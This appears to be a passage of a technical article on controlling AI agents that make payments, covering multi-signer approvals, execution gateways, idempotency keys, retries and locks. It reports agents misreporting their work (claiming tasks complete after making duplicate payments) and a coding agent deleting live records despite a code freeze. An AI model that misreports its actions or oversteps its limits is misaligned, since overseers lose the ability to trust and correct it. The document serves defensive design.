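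Schrock's draft is much longer and closes most of these gaps:

| Question | Kumaresan | Schrock |
|---|---|---|
| What does each signature cover? | A decision on one intent | A hash of the full action, the policy, the intended gateway, a one-time number and an expiry |
| Who chooses the signers? | The intent lists them | The list must match the one that current policy selects |
| What happens if nobody answers? | The default applies; for a single signer it can be approval | The request expires |
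| How long does a completed approval last? | No stated limit | Until the expiry, 15 minutes after issue in the example |
| What prevents a second use? | A unique label on the intent | A shared record of used approvals |

Schrock also guards against combining signatures from different attempts. Suppose the finance manager approves the payment and the director refuses it. The agent asks again, and this time a deputy approves but the manager has doubts and does not answer. An attacker could try to combine the manager's signature from the first attempt with the deputy's from the second. Every signer in one attempt therefore signs the same random number, and the gateway refuses signatures with different numbers. The number comes from a component the gateway trusts, never from the agent.

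A check under this draft has three possible results: the approval satisfies the requirements, it definitely fails them, or the software cannot tell, for example because the register of revoked keys is offline. If the software cannot tell, the gateway must not pay. Even when the approval passes, Schrock treats it only as evidence, and another part of the system still decides whether to allow the action.

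Some evidence suggests that the logic works. Schrock reports a mathematical model in which software verified ten properties, including that the agent cannot approve its own request. Without the record of used approvals in the model, the software found a way to use the same approval twice. The model assumes perfect signatures and does not cover collusion between signers or errors in the software that reads the records.

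The newest checking procedure has one reference program and 27 test cases, both from the same project. An outside developer's program passed 164 tests in July 2026, but those tests covered an earlier version. Neither set of tests shows how the system performs in a working company.

### The four conditions in Guarded Commits

A valid signature can still belong to the wrong stage of a process. For example, a company might let the finance manager approve payments to existing suppliers but require the purchasing manager to approve the first payment to a new one. If the agent gets the finance manager's approval and then pays a new supplier, the signature is genuine but comes from the wrong person.

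Bindschaedler and colleagues designed a check that covers the route as well as the record. Their example is a code change that an agent wrote and a person must approve before it joins the main version of a program. A component called a commit adapter, which does the same job as the execution gateway, lets the action run only if it meets four conditions:

1. **The right approval step came first.** The adapter compares the steps the software took with a plan that lists the approval required on each route. Approval on a different route does not count.
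2. **The approval belongs to this run.** The system fixes the policy version and the set of earlier records when the workflow starts, and the decision must rest on both.
3. **The approved item has not changed.** Its hash must match the one in the approval. If the reviewer edited the item, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may go out.
4. **Any shortcut is valid.** To reuse an earlier decision, the system must show that the new case matches the old one and that the earlier reviewer still has the necessary authority, and it must write a new record. An automatic decision must pass the checks that its rule declares.

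The third condition is useful for payments because signers often correct small errors. If the finance manager changes $250,000 to $205,000, the record shows who changed it and the gateway can pay only the corrected amount. In a two-signer scheme, the director would have to approve the new amount too.

The second condition conflicts with Schrock's approach. Suppose the company discovers a fraud and bans payments above $200,000 while the $250,000 payment is waiting for a signature. Guarded Commits allows the payment to finish under the old policy because it started under that policy. Schrock requires the gateway to check the current policy and refuse an approval that cites the old one. Fixing the policy at the start makes it easier to reconstruct a decision later, but for large payments it is safer to record the old version and apply the new one.

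Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on 271,035 records of past human decisions. The records covered 33,056 code changes written by agents, 236,532 sections of machine-translated Wikipedia articles and 1,447 suggestions from a writing assistant. They converted each record into their format and asked what would have happened under different review policies.

The system reproduced the recorded hash in all 252,386 cases that had a stored item to compare. In a separate test, the checker correctly classified all 999 artificial plans, some of which had a missing, wrong or incomplete approval step. These results show that the records can be rebuilt and that the checker handles the faults its designers chose, but not that the design stops a harmful action.

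One shortcut, reusing decisions only for exact matches, would have avoided 0.9% of the code reviews, and the reused decisions almost never differed from the human reviewers' decisions. For writing suggestions, it would have avoided 72% of reviews, but about 38% of the reused decisions would have differed.

The worst shortcut was a rule that let short, apparently low-risk translations skip review. It avoided another 8.2% of translation reviews, but about 63% of those extra decisions disagreed with the recorded human ones. The researchers were able to trace the problem to that rule using the records. A payment system could make the same mistake by paying this month's invoice because the signers approved last month's, and for large payments the time saved is not worth that risk.

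The study has two limits that matter for the $250,000 payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare their design with an approval system in use, so nobody knows whether it would catch more errors than existing tools. The design also allows only one decision source for each approval step. They say it could extend to several signers, but have not worked out how to handle signers who have conflicts of interest or are not independent. A company that needs two signers would have to use another scheme for that part.

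### Why only the gateway should hold the credentials

All these checks are useless if the agent can reach the bank without going through them. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that before companies used agents, the person who approved a code change usually also held the login needed to carry it out. Now the agent may hold the login while a person reviews the change on another screen, so the agent can act without waiting for the person's decision.

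The Replit agent that erased live records in July 2025 had been told to observe a code freeze, but it had access to the live database. Without the database password, it could not have run the command that erased the records.

Coding agents often have this weakness. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Claude Code and Cursor, another coding tool, restrict access to files and the network but typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach. They suggest three ways to move credentials out of the agent's reach, which a company can combine:

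- The system issues a short-lived credential for one approved action and gives it only to the gateway.
- The network blocks the agent from the bank's servers and accepts payment instructions only from the gateway.
- The operating system runs the agent in an isolated environment where it cannot read the credential and can only ask the gateway to act.

For the supplier payment, the agent can only propose a payment and ask about its status. The company then has to look for other routes to the bank, because missing even one would let the agent pay without sign-off. A browser on the agent's machine may have a saved banking password, an old script may contain a working key, or the agent may be able to reset an employee's password by reading their email.

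The gateway should also build the bank instruction from the signed record. If it checks the record but then sends a separate instruction supplied by the agent, the two can differ, and the company can make a payment that nobody signed, which the signatures were supposed to prevent.

Schrock ranks systems by where the check happens. In the strongest class, the system that carries out the action, such as the bank's payment system, verifies the approval. In the second class, a gateway between the agent and the bank verifies it. In the weakest, the action runs regardless, and the signatures serve only as evidence for an audit. Schrock forbids companies from claiming a stronger class than the one they use.

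Most companies' payments will fall in the middle class, because their bank will not check their internal approvals. This arrangement protects them against a mistaken or hijacked agent, but not against an employee who can change the gateway's code or copy its bank credentials. Changing the code or accessing the credentials also needs two people's approval, and the agent should have no part in either.

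## Carrying out a signed action at most once

The gateway sent the signed $250,000 instruction to the bank and has received no reply after thirty seconds, so the outcome is unknown. The gateway now has to decide whether to send the instruction again.

### What a timeout can mean

The gateway gets the same timeout in three different cases. The request may never have reached the bank, in which case the bank will not pay. The bank may have paid, but its reply got lost. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the bank will pay in a minute or an hour.

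Asking the bank doesn't always settle the matter. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a test of how language models respond to timeouts, point out that "not found" can be the answer in all three cases. A lookup may miss requests that are still in progress, and a list of completed payments may lag behind the payments themselves. The total that leaves the account depends on what the gateway does next:

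| What happened | Gateway does nothing | Gateway sends again | Gateway sends again with the original idempotency key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request lost | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Request still on its way | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Reply lost | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |

The last column assumes that the gateway sent a key the first time and that the bank recognises it.

Error messages can be just as ambiguous. *Advanced error handling*, by the payment company Stripe, tells developers to treat a "500" response, the standard code for an internal server error, as an unknown outcome, because the operation may have taken effect anyway. A network can also deliver one request twice, and the gateway then gets an ordinary success message, so nothing prompts it to check for a duplicate.

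### When doing nothing is safer

With at-most-once behaviour, the sender requests a $250,000 payment to a supplier once and never repeats the request, so the supplier may get nothing. With at-least-once behaviour, the sender repeats the request until a reply arrives, so the supplier may be paid twice. Exactly-once behaviour means the supplier is paid once. The sender cannot guarantee this alone, because it has to keep repeating the request and relies on the receiver to ignore the repeats.

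If the receiver can't recognise repeats, the company has to risk either a missing payment or a double one. A missing payment is usually easier to repair. Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* explains that Google's service for starting scheduled jobs generally skips a job rather than risk starting it twice, because the job's owner can notice a skipped job and act, but can't recall a newsletter that went out twice. The right choice depends on the job, since some jobs, such as clearing out old files, can safely run twice, and others, such as the monthly payroll, can't be skipped.

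Suppose paying the supplier late costs the company a $5,000 discount, and paying twice costs it $25,000 on average because the supplier usually returns the money. Resending the payment without a key is then worthwhile only if the chance that the first payment went through, or still will, is below one in six. If the recipient would keep the whole $250,000 duplicate, the chance has to be below 2%. After a timeout, the gateway will rarely have evidence that the chance is that low.

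Doing nothing is only a temporary answer, since somebody still has to find out what happened. Davidovič says this requires either that the operation be harmless to repeat or that the service be able to look up the operation's state unambiguously.

Google's scheduler can check whether a job has already been started because it sets each job's name in advance and includes the scheduled time in it. If the server that starts jobs crashes, its replacement looks for those names and starts only the jobs it doesn't find. Without the time in the name, the replacement might fail to match a finished job to its scheduled run and start it again.

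### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key also gives the operation a name in advance, but the receiver does the checking. The current rules in Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and its error-handling guide work like this for version 1 of its programming interface:

1. The gateway creates the key and saves it before contacting Stripe. Stripe's software libraries can generate keys themselves, but a program that may restart between attempts has to save its own. Otherwise it could return with a fresh key, and Stripe would treat the repeat as a new payment.
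2. The gateway sends the key with the payment request. Once Stripe begins carrying out the request, it stores the result under that key, whether the result is a success or an error.
3. If the gateway repeats the request with the same key, Stripe returns the stored result and does not pay again. If the original request is still running, Stripe can return a conflict error instead. The gateway should then wait and try again with the same key, because a new key could start a second payment.
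4. If the repeat has a different amount or account, Stripe refuses it.
5. After at least 24 hours, Stripe may delete the key. A later request with that key would count as new and could pay the supplier twice.

Stripe stores nothing if it rejects a request before starting work, for example because a field is invalid or the gateway has sent too many requests. The gateway can retry the rejected request once it has fixed the problem.

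The stored result can also be out of date. If the first attempt ended in a 500 error, version 1 of Stripe's interface keeps returning that error, even if Stripe has since repaired the operation and created the payment. To learn that the supplier has been paid, the gateway has to look up the payment or wait for Stripe's notification. Stripe recommends attaching the company's own reference to each payment so that the company's software can match the payment to its records. Version 2 handles this better because repeating the request makes Stripe try to finish the failed work and report the new result.

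Key expiry matters most when a failure happens just before a weekend. Suppose the payment times out at 17:00 on Friday and a restarted job retries it at 9:00 on Monday, 64 hours later. Stripe may have deleted a version 1 key by then, and a Lead Bank key would have expired after 48 hours. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes for its billing service. Version 2 of Stripe's interface recognises repeats for 30 days.

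The gateway should therefore save the time of the first attempt with the key, and stop retrying before the window closes. Stripe advises against retrying after that with either the old key or a new one. The company should check its records with Stripe, and contact support if they don't show whether the request went through.

### One approval, one key

A key prevents a duplicate payment only if every attempt uses the same key. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can bypass this protection without malice. A user confirms a $500 transfer, and the system issues a single-use token. The transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost. The agent requests the transfer again, and the system issues a new token because it has recorded only that the old one was used. The second transfer also succeeds, so the account pays $1,000 when the user confirmed only $500, even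 though each token was used only once.

Their remedy counts uses of the confirmation instead of uses of the token. The system keeps one permanent record for each combination of action and confirmation, and returns the existing record when a request is repeated. The idempotency key is a hash of that record's identifier, the tool's name and the number of the permitted use. An approval for one payment has only use number one, so every attempt produces the same key, however often the agent restarts, rewrites its plan or passes the task to another agent.

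Before contacting the bank, the gateway marks the use as "prepared". The database allows only one request to do this, so two copies of an agent can't both start the payment. If the reply gets lost, the gateway resumes the prepared payment with the same key. Xu and colleagues also built a version that kept all its records on a server and sent the agent no signed token, and it gave the same protection. A company can therefore choose whichever format suits its software, as long as the record survives restarts. In both versions the bank must also recognise repeated keys, because the gateway's records can't stop the bank from making a resumed payment twice.

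*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) uses a simpler recipe, making the key from the agent's identity, the kind of action, its details and the time period of the attempt. This can let one action run twice or block a separate action that should run. If the period is an hour and the gateway tries again after 30 seconds, one retry in 120 will fall in the next hour and get a new key. A replacement agent with a different identity will also get a new key. Two separate purchases of the same $50 item within the hour would share a key, so the shop would receive only one payment. A key derived from the approval record avoids all three problems.

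A permanent rule against paying more than the invoice total blocks a second full payment when an invoice arrives twice and receives two approvals, but still allows the company to pay in instalments. The key can therefore stay tied to the approval. Stripe suggests deriving the key from something like a shopping cart's identifier, and the equivalent here would be the invoice. But a key derived from the invoice would block the duplicate payment only if the second attempt came before the key expired, and it could also block a legitimate second instalment.

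Signers may want to correct a payment while its outcome is unknown. If they approve $205,000 instead of $250,000, the new approval produces a new key, so the bank could make both payments. Stripe therefore advises confirming that the original operation failed and has stopped running before sending a corrected one.

The gateway should attach the key, because models can choose the wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a valid key, clear rules for using it and a timeout. In one version, the prompt also listed an invalid "candidate recovery key", and GPT-5.6 Luna retried correctly with the original key in only 10 of 40 trials. When the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", it did so in 39 of 40. The other two models were correct every time. Liu and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning and used only four kinds of software task, so the rates may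 not carry over to a payment agent. Even so, a company has no reason to risk paying twice because of how a prompt labels a key.

### What agents did in 25,930 simulated episodes

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested whether a good enough agent could manage without keys. Li built six simulated services, together called LIMBO, covering social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carried out ordinary tasks on them, such as charging customers for an invoice or announcing a product release. Li caused faults at chosen moments and counted each action's effects from the services' own records. The study covered nine models and 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at a task.

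Every task told the agent to perform each action exactly once. The six most capable models, which Li calls frontier models, still produced duplicates at very different rates:

| Fault | What the agent received | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The action took effect but the service reported an error | Error 500 | 8% |
| The request was still in flight and took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
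| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

The models did well after a lost reply because they checked whether the action had taken effect before repeating it, although two weaker models produced duplicates in 18% of these cases. But when the request was still in flight, the check found nothing and the agent repeated the action. In 297 episodes the agent repeated it within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of those ended in a duplicate. In another 123 the agent waited at least a minute first, and all of these ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these 123 agents were using services whose listings were slow to update, and they had allowed for that delay but not for the extra time the request spent in flight.

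GPT-6 Astra did best with requests in flight, at 25%, sometimes because it asked a person instead of trying again. When agents never repeated the request, duplicates occurred in only 1% of 84 episodes. With repeated delivery, the agent got a success message and had no reason to do anything, so being careful afterwards could not help.

Frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of non-repeatable actions when they could look up whether an earlier attempt had taken effect, but only 13% when the service offered no lookup. Without a lookup, they usually asked the simulated operator, who knew the true outcome. A bank lookup that omits pending payments could therefore do more harm than no lookup.

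Li then changed the services so that every action accepted a key, and told the agents about it in the tool descriptions. The overall duplicate rate across the four models tested fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault. They repeated 432 requests with the original key while the first attempt was in flight, and none caused a duplicate. Of 56 other repeated requests whose first attempt had carried no key, 68% caused duplicates. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, such as by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. Li suggests that the software around the model should assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

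Changing that software without adding keys did much less. Li ran the same tests through three commercial agent programs, and their duplicate rates were 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for a minimal program running the same models. Automatic retries without keys cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated the request before reporting the timeout to the model. A company should check whether the network library in its gateway retries requests automatically by default.

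A safety layer described as checking before each retry also made one model, GPT-6 Sol, more likely to duplicate an action when the earlier request was still in flight. With the layer, the model asked a person for help in 3% of these cases, down from 12%. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%, since the layer couldn't detect in-flight requests either.

The agents' own reports were no help in finding duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. A finance team that reads only the agent's summary would probably not learn about the second $250,000 payment until it checked the bank statement.

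These rates apply only after a fault. Suppose one payment in 200 loses its reply and one in 10,000 is still in flight when the gateway stops waiting. At Li's rates, 100,000 payments would produce about 2.5 duplicates from the 500 lost replies and 5.6 from the ten requests in flight, so the rarer fault would cause more duplicates. Li's billing service accepted keys from the start, so a bank that doesn't accept them could have more duplicates.

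The study is a preprint by a single author, Li, who works at Microsoft. The services were simulated, and the tasks had no signers. Li planned the main comparison in advance but added the tests with keys on every action later, and describes them as exploratory. The exact percentages could easily be different at a real bank, but Li also proves that checking fails and keys succeed, so those findings don't depend only on the percentages.

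### Why checking first cannot be enough

Li's first proposition is that checking before a retry can't guarantee a single effect unless the sender knows the longest time a request can stay in flight. Li proves this by comparing a case where the bank never receives the payment request with one where the request is delayed and the bank will act on it later. Until the bank acts on the delayed request, the gateway gets the same timeout and the same "not found" in both cases.

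Suppose the gateway's rule is to keep checking for ten minutes and then send the payment again. It needs some rule like this, or the supplier would never get paid in the first case. Suppose also that in the second case the bank acts on the original request after twelve minutes. At ten minutes the gateway has the same information as in the first case, so it sends the payment again. Two minutes later the original goes through as well. A longer wait doesn't solve the problem, because the original could take longer still.

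The proof does not apply if the gateway leaves the payment unfinished and asks a person, or if it relies on a limit that the bank guarantees. For example, if the bank promises to drop any request after two minutes, the gateway can wait two minutes plus any lag in the listing, and then trust the lookup. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

The second proposition is that repeating the request with the same key until an answer arrives is enough, provided that the service acts on each key at most once and returns the original outcome to repeats. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including the delayed original and any network duplicates, so at most one can take effect. The gateway keeps trying until it gets an acknowledgement, so at least one does. The service must also resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

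The proof assumes that keys never expire, but real services expire them. If the bank deletes the key after 24 hours and the delayed original request arrives after 25, the proof no longer guarantees that the action is carried out at most once. The proof also assumes that the gateway can eventually get a conclusive answer, and a stored 500 error is inconclusive.

Li compared waiting with keys for requests still in flight, using four models. In one set of tests the delay was always 90 seconds, and in the other it varied from 40 seconds to two hours:

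| Approach | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, varying delay | Average simulated time per episode, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait five minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys accepted on every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| The same, with software that attaches keys | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

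Waiting works better than keys when the delay is short and known, at least with agents that sometimes forget the key. When delays varied, even an hour's wait was too short in 18% of the test cases. Li chose the spread of delays, so the 84% would change with a different spread. Li's results also suggest that checking without keys can leave quite a large window for duplicates when requests are in flight, although Mansoor and colleagues describe it as a "small window".

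### An allowance that stays spent

Many banks and internal systems don't accept keys, so the company also needs to limit how many times an approval can be used. In KedgeFlow, each approval creates an allowance for one attempt. The gateway marks the allowance as spent before it obtains the bank credentials or sends anything. If the reply is lost, the allowance stays spent and the gateway records the outcome as unknown. Asking the bank what happened can update that record, but never sends the payment again or restores the allowance. If the company reissues an unused permission, perhaps because a policy changed, the new version shares the old one's allowance.

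This is at-most-once behaviour, and it means some approved payments never happen. If the gateway crashes just after marking the allowance as used, the supplier gets nothing and the approval can't be used again. He and Yu identify five points at which a crash leaves the record incomplete. They found these by reading the code and did not test them by crashing the system. Their recovery rules still help with each one. For example, a record that no payment was sent should not be treated as proof that the bank made none, and software should never restore a used allowance automatically.

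He and Yu's concurrency test made 6,560 competing claims on 82 allowances, but none led to a request to a target system, so the test measured permissions and not payments. They have not tested several sites or the loss of part of the database. They also assume that nobody restores an old copy of the records. If an engineer restores Thursday's backup on Friday, every allowance spent between the two becomes available again. The company should block all those allowances until it has compared them with the bank's records.

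A spent allowance and an idempotency key work well together. The allowance prevents a second attempt under a new name, and the key makes it safe to repeat the first. For the $250,000 payment, the gateway could handle a timeout like this:

1. It records the outcome as unknown and keeps the approval spent.
2. If the bank accepts keys and the original key is still valid, it sends the identical request again with that key.
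3. If not, it looks up the payment by its reference. A completed payment settles the question. "Not found" does so only if the bank confirms that the original request has ended and cannot take effect later.
4. If the answer is still unclear, a person contacts the bank. Nobody approves a replacement until the bank has given that confirmation.

Liu and colleagues use the same test, under which a retry is justified only if a valid key protects it or the evidence shows that the earlier attempt has not taken effect and will not do so later. By their standard, a retry that causes no duplicate can still be a mistake, because the sender was only lucky.

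Agents can also do damage during recovery without repeating an action. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), a study of recorded agent runs, found that a third of harmful recoveries involved deletions or wrong first-time changes, which keys cover only partially. For example, an agent might delete an invoice record that it wrongly believes is a duplicate. The gateway should treat such a repair as a new action, with its own tier and, where required, its own signatures.

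### When sign-off makes earlier code run again

An approval often arrives hours after the agent asked for it, so the agent's software saves its progress, stops, and resumes when the signer answers. In some agent frameworks, resuming repeats work that came before the pause, so waiting for sign-off on one action can cause an earlier action to be carried out twice.

LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, works this way by design. Developers divide a workflow into steps called nodes, and a command called "interrupt" pauses a node to wait for a person. According to LangChain's current documentation, once the person answers, the workflow runs the whole node again from the start rather than continuing from the line where it paused. This time, the interrupt command returns the person's answer instead of pausing.

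Suppose one node emails the supplier that payment is coming, pauses for the finance manager's approval, pays a $10,000 deposit, pauses for the finance director's approval, and then pays the rest. The first run sends the email and pauses. After the manager approves, the node restarts from the beginning, sends a second email, pays the deposit, and pauses. After the director approves, it restarts again, sends a third email, and pays the deposit a second time before paying the rest. The supplier receives $10,000 too much, even though each signer approved only one payment.

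LangChain advises developers to put side effects such as payments after the pause, preferably in separate nodes, or to make them safe to repeat. A payment placed after the pause still needs its idempotency key. LangChain warns that if the node pays and then crashes before it finishes, a retry can pay again. It also recommends rereading prices, stock and policies after a long pause.

Developers can miss that code before an `interrupt()` call runs again on resume until they see the repeats. *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post by Anthony on LangChain's forum, describes a team that found duplicate log lines after every resume and had code that was supposed to run once per approval. The reply said that LangGraph has no supported way to detect inside a node that it is resuming. An internal marker exists, but ordinary retries also set it. The reply recommended splitting the node or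 saving a record that the work is done. If the program crashes after sending an email but before saving that record, it can send the email again, so the receiving system still needs to guard against duplicates for any step with an outside effect.

Switching frameworks can change the rules without warning. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five of them, using scripted workflows without a language model:

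| Framework and version | What Khan found |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Did not repeat completed work after a pause, but repeated recorded work after the process was killed |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated completed steps after restoring a saved run, although its documentation says it won't |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Replays the code before a pause, as its documentation says |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
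| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Was the only one to reject altered saved data with a clear error |

The LangGraph result covers only work that had finished before the pause, so it doesn't conflict with the rule that an unfinished node starts again. These frameworks change quickly, and LangGraph's documentation already refers to a later version than the one Khan tested, so a company should repeat the test whenever it upgrades.

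The most dangerous failure for sign-off occurred when several processes resumed the same paused LangGraph workflow at once, which could happen if a signer's click reaches two servers. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action, so five processes would have made five payments. In the other four settings, at least 93% of the processes did. When two processes ran on separate machines, both carried out the action in all ten trials. Khan also built an optional add-on that uses a shared database to mark the approval as used before any step runs. In tests, it let one process through and refused the rest. Khan is an independent researcher who had not released the test code when the paper appeared, so others still need to confirm these results.

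The gateway can prevent this without relying on the framework. For approvals handled by an outside system, LangChain advises submitting the job once, saving its identifier, and treating a resume only as a sign that the person has returned. The workflow then checks with the outside system whether the signers approved and whether the job has run. For the supplier payment, that outside system is the gateway. Five resumed processes would all check the status of the same payment, and none could start another.

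## Allowing only one running instance to act

The gateway can stop five resumed processes from each using the same approval. It helps less when two copies of an agent start from the same invoice, because each copy makes its own proposal and can get its own approval. A singleton execution lock addresses this by letting only one copy work at a time. But a copy can lose the lock without detecting it and keep working.

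### How a second copy starts

Two copies of a job often run at once because the schedule starts a new run before the last one finishes. In iximiuz Labs' *CronJob Pileup*, a training exercise, a job starts every minute and takes about 90 seconds, so two runs overlap for half of every minute. An hourly payment job might take ten minutes for most of the month but 70 minutes at month-end, when there are the most invoices, so its runs would overlap only on those days.

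An automatic restart also leaves two copies running if the old one was only slow, or had lost its connection to the hosting software but could still reach the bank.

Failover, the switch to a standby system, has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a company keeps a standby copy at a second site and the link between the sites breaks. The standby can't reach the main copy, so it takes over even though the main copy is still running.

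People also start duplicates. On the morning after an outage, for example, the finance manager and an engineer may each notice that no payments have gone out, and each start the job by hand.

### Why both copies pass every check

Suppose two copies of the AI read the inbox at 9:00, find invoice 4417 unpaid, and propose paying it. Each proposal is correct on its own. If the signers mistake the second request for a resend of the first, or a deputy handles it, both payments get valid approvals, with different one-time numbers and idempotency keys. Because each check covers only one $250,000 payment, none catches that the company could pay $500,000.

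Routine actions have even less protection because no signer sees them. If the agent pays 200 invoices of $50 each per day without approval, two copies can pay out $20,000 a day instead of $10,000.

With a lock, the second copy has to wait for the first to finish. It must then read the invoice again. If it relies on what it read at 9:00, it will still treat the invoice as unpaid, and the lock will only delay the duplicate payment.

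### Three locks, from weakest to strongest

How strong a lock needs to be depends on what happens when it fails. Kleppmann (2016) distinguishes locks used for efficiency from locks used for correctness. If an efficiency lock fails, two machines do the same work and the company pays a few cents more for computing, or a user gets the same notification twice. If a correctness lock fails, data can be lost or a patient can get the wrong dose of a drug. A lock on supplier payments is a correctness lock.

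| Lock | Copies it covers | After a crash | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| File on one machine | Those on that machine that use the same file | The operating system frees it | Copies on other machines |
| Unique row in a database | All that use that database | The row stays until somebody deletes it | A backup database that lacks the newest row |
| Lease in a store that several machines agree on | All that use that store | The lease expires | A copy that keeps working after expiry |

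The agent asks the operating system for an exclusive lock on a file, and exits if another process already has it. The agent doesn't need to renew the lock, and the operating system releases it when the agent closes the file or ends. This is enough for a job that can only run on one server. It doesn't stop a standby at another site from acting, and two containers (isolated packages of software) on one machine may each lock a private copy of the file.

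Some programs create a file and treat its existence as the lock. If the program crashes, the file remains and blocks every later run. Someone then deletes it by hand, possibly while the old process is still running.

**A unique row in a database** can ensure that only one copy of the agent acts at a time. Before acting, each copy tries to insert a row named, for example, "payments from main account". The database allows only one row with that name, so if two copies try at once, one succeeds and the other gets an error. The successful copy deletes the row when it finishes. A plain row never expires, so the copy doesn't need to renew it, but if the copy crashes, the row remains and blocks other copies until it is deleted.

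The row is only as reliable as the database's backup arrangements. The Main Thread, a newsletter, describes how a lock can fail in Redis, a fast database often used for short-lived shared data. The main server confirms a lock but crashes before copying it to the backup server, which then takes over with no record of the lock and grants it to another running instance. Any database that copies its records to a backup after a delay has this weakness.

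**A lease can be kept in a store that several machines agree on.** ZooKeeper, etcd and Google's Chubby all use consensus algorithms to keep their records consistent across several servers, according to Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager*. A change counts only after a majority of the servers have recorded it. With five servers, a majority is three, and any two groups of three share at least one server, which would expose a second grant of the same lease. The store keeps working if two of the five fail.

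A 30-second lease then works in three steps:

1. **Acquire.** The copy asks for the lock. If no unexpired lease exists, the store records the copy's name, the expiry time and a new fencing token, one higher than the last, in a single indivisible step.
2. **Renew.** Every ten seconds, the copy asks for another 30 seconds. If the store doesn't answer, the copy can try again before the lease runs out.
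3. **Release.** When the copy finishes, it deletes the lease, but only if the record still has its own name and token. Without that condition, a copy that finished late could delete its successor's lease and let in a third copy.

Releasing the lock promptly means the next copy doesn't have to wait for it to expire. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has an optional setting that does this for one of its components when the leader changes.

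A database row can also work as a lease if the company adds an expiry time and a token and uses the database's clock to determine when the lease has ended. The lease still depends on the row surviving a database crash.

These locks normally restrict only programs that ask for them. In Chubby, for example, a program can open a file without holding its lock, and holding the lock does not keep other programs out (Burrows, 2006, *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*). An old payment script that never asks for the lock can therefore run beside the agent that holds it, so the gateway should refuse any payment that arrives without a current token.

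### Where leases come from

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for a different purpose, keeping copies of files up to date on many workstations. A lease gives its holder certain rights over a piece of data for a limited time. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server will not let anyone change that file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change.

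The holder has to treat the lease as slightly shorter than the server does, since the permission takes time to arrive and the two clocks may differ. Gray and Cheriton give the usable time as:

usable time = lease length − time for the lease to arrive − allowance for clock differences

If the lease lasts 30 seconds, the message takes 0.2 seconds and the clocks may differ by up to two seconds, the copy holding the lease should stop after 27.8 seconds. A fast server clock or a slow holder clock is dangerous because the server may give the lease to another copy while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors make the holder stop too soon, which only adds some extra messages.

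In their design, the server that granted the leases also stored the files, so every change had to pass through it. A payment system lacks this advantage because the lock store and the bank are separate, and the lock store cannot stop a payment that is sent late.

### A frozen copy and a late payment

To see what the lock can do alone, suppose the gateway keeps no record of used approvals and the bank ignores idempotency keys. Copies A and B both try to carry out the approved $250,000 payment.

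| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Copy A takes a 30-second lease and gets token 33 |
| 10 | A confirms that it has 20 seconds left, then freezes just before sending the payment |
| 30 | A's lease expires |
| 31 | Copy B takes the lease and gets token 34 |
| 35 | B sends the payment with token 34 |
| 50 | A wakes and sends its payment with token 33 |

Without a token check, both payments go out and the supplier gets $500,000. The lock store worked correctly, because it never had two current leases. A made the second payment because its last check was 40 seconds old and it received no signal that it had been frozen.

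Kleppmann explains that another check just before sending wouldn't solve this, because a program can freeze between the check and sending. HBase, a database for large data sets, used to have this bug. Many programming languages occasionally pause a program to clear unused memory (garbage collection). These pauses are usually short, but some have lasted several minutes. A program can also freeze while it waits for a disk or a busy processor.

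The network can also delay a request that the program sent on time. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds, three times as long as the lease in the example.

Fencing tokens solve the problem in the timeline. The target records the highest token it has accepted, which is 34 after second 35, and refuses A's payment because A's token, 33, is lower. A bank is unlikely to check a company's own tokens, so the gateway has to do it. The gateway must compare the token and record the new highest value in one indivisible step, or two requests could pass at the same moment.

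Chubby has used tokens, known there as "sequencers", since its early years. A sequencer contains the lock's name, the mode in which the client holds it, and a number that increases with each new grant. Burrows reports that protecting an existing file server this way required adding two statements and including one more value in each write request.

For targets that cannot check sequencers, Chubby has a cruder protection called a lock-delay. When a holder fails or becomes unreachable, Chubby stops anyone else from taking the lock for up to a minute. With the full delay, B could not start until second 90. A's late payment at second 50 would go through first, and B could then find invoice 4417 already paid. If A froze for two minutes, the delay would be too short. Burrows calls the method imperfect, but it helps with ordinary delays and requires no change to the target.

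### What a token cannot stop

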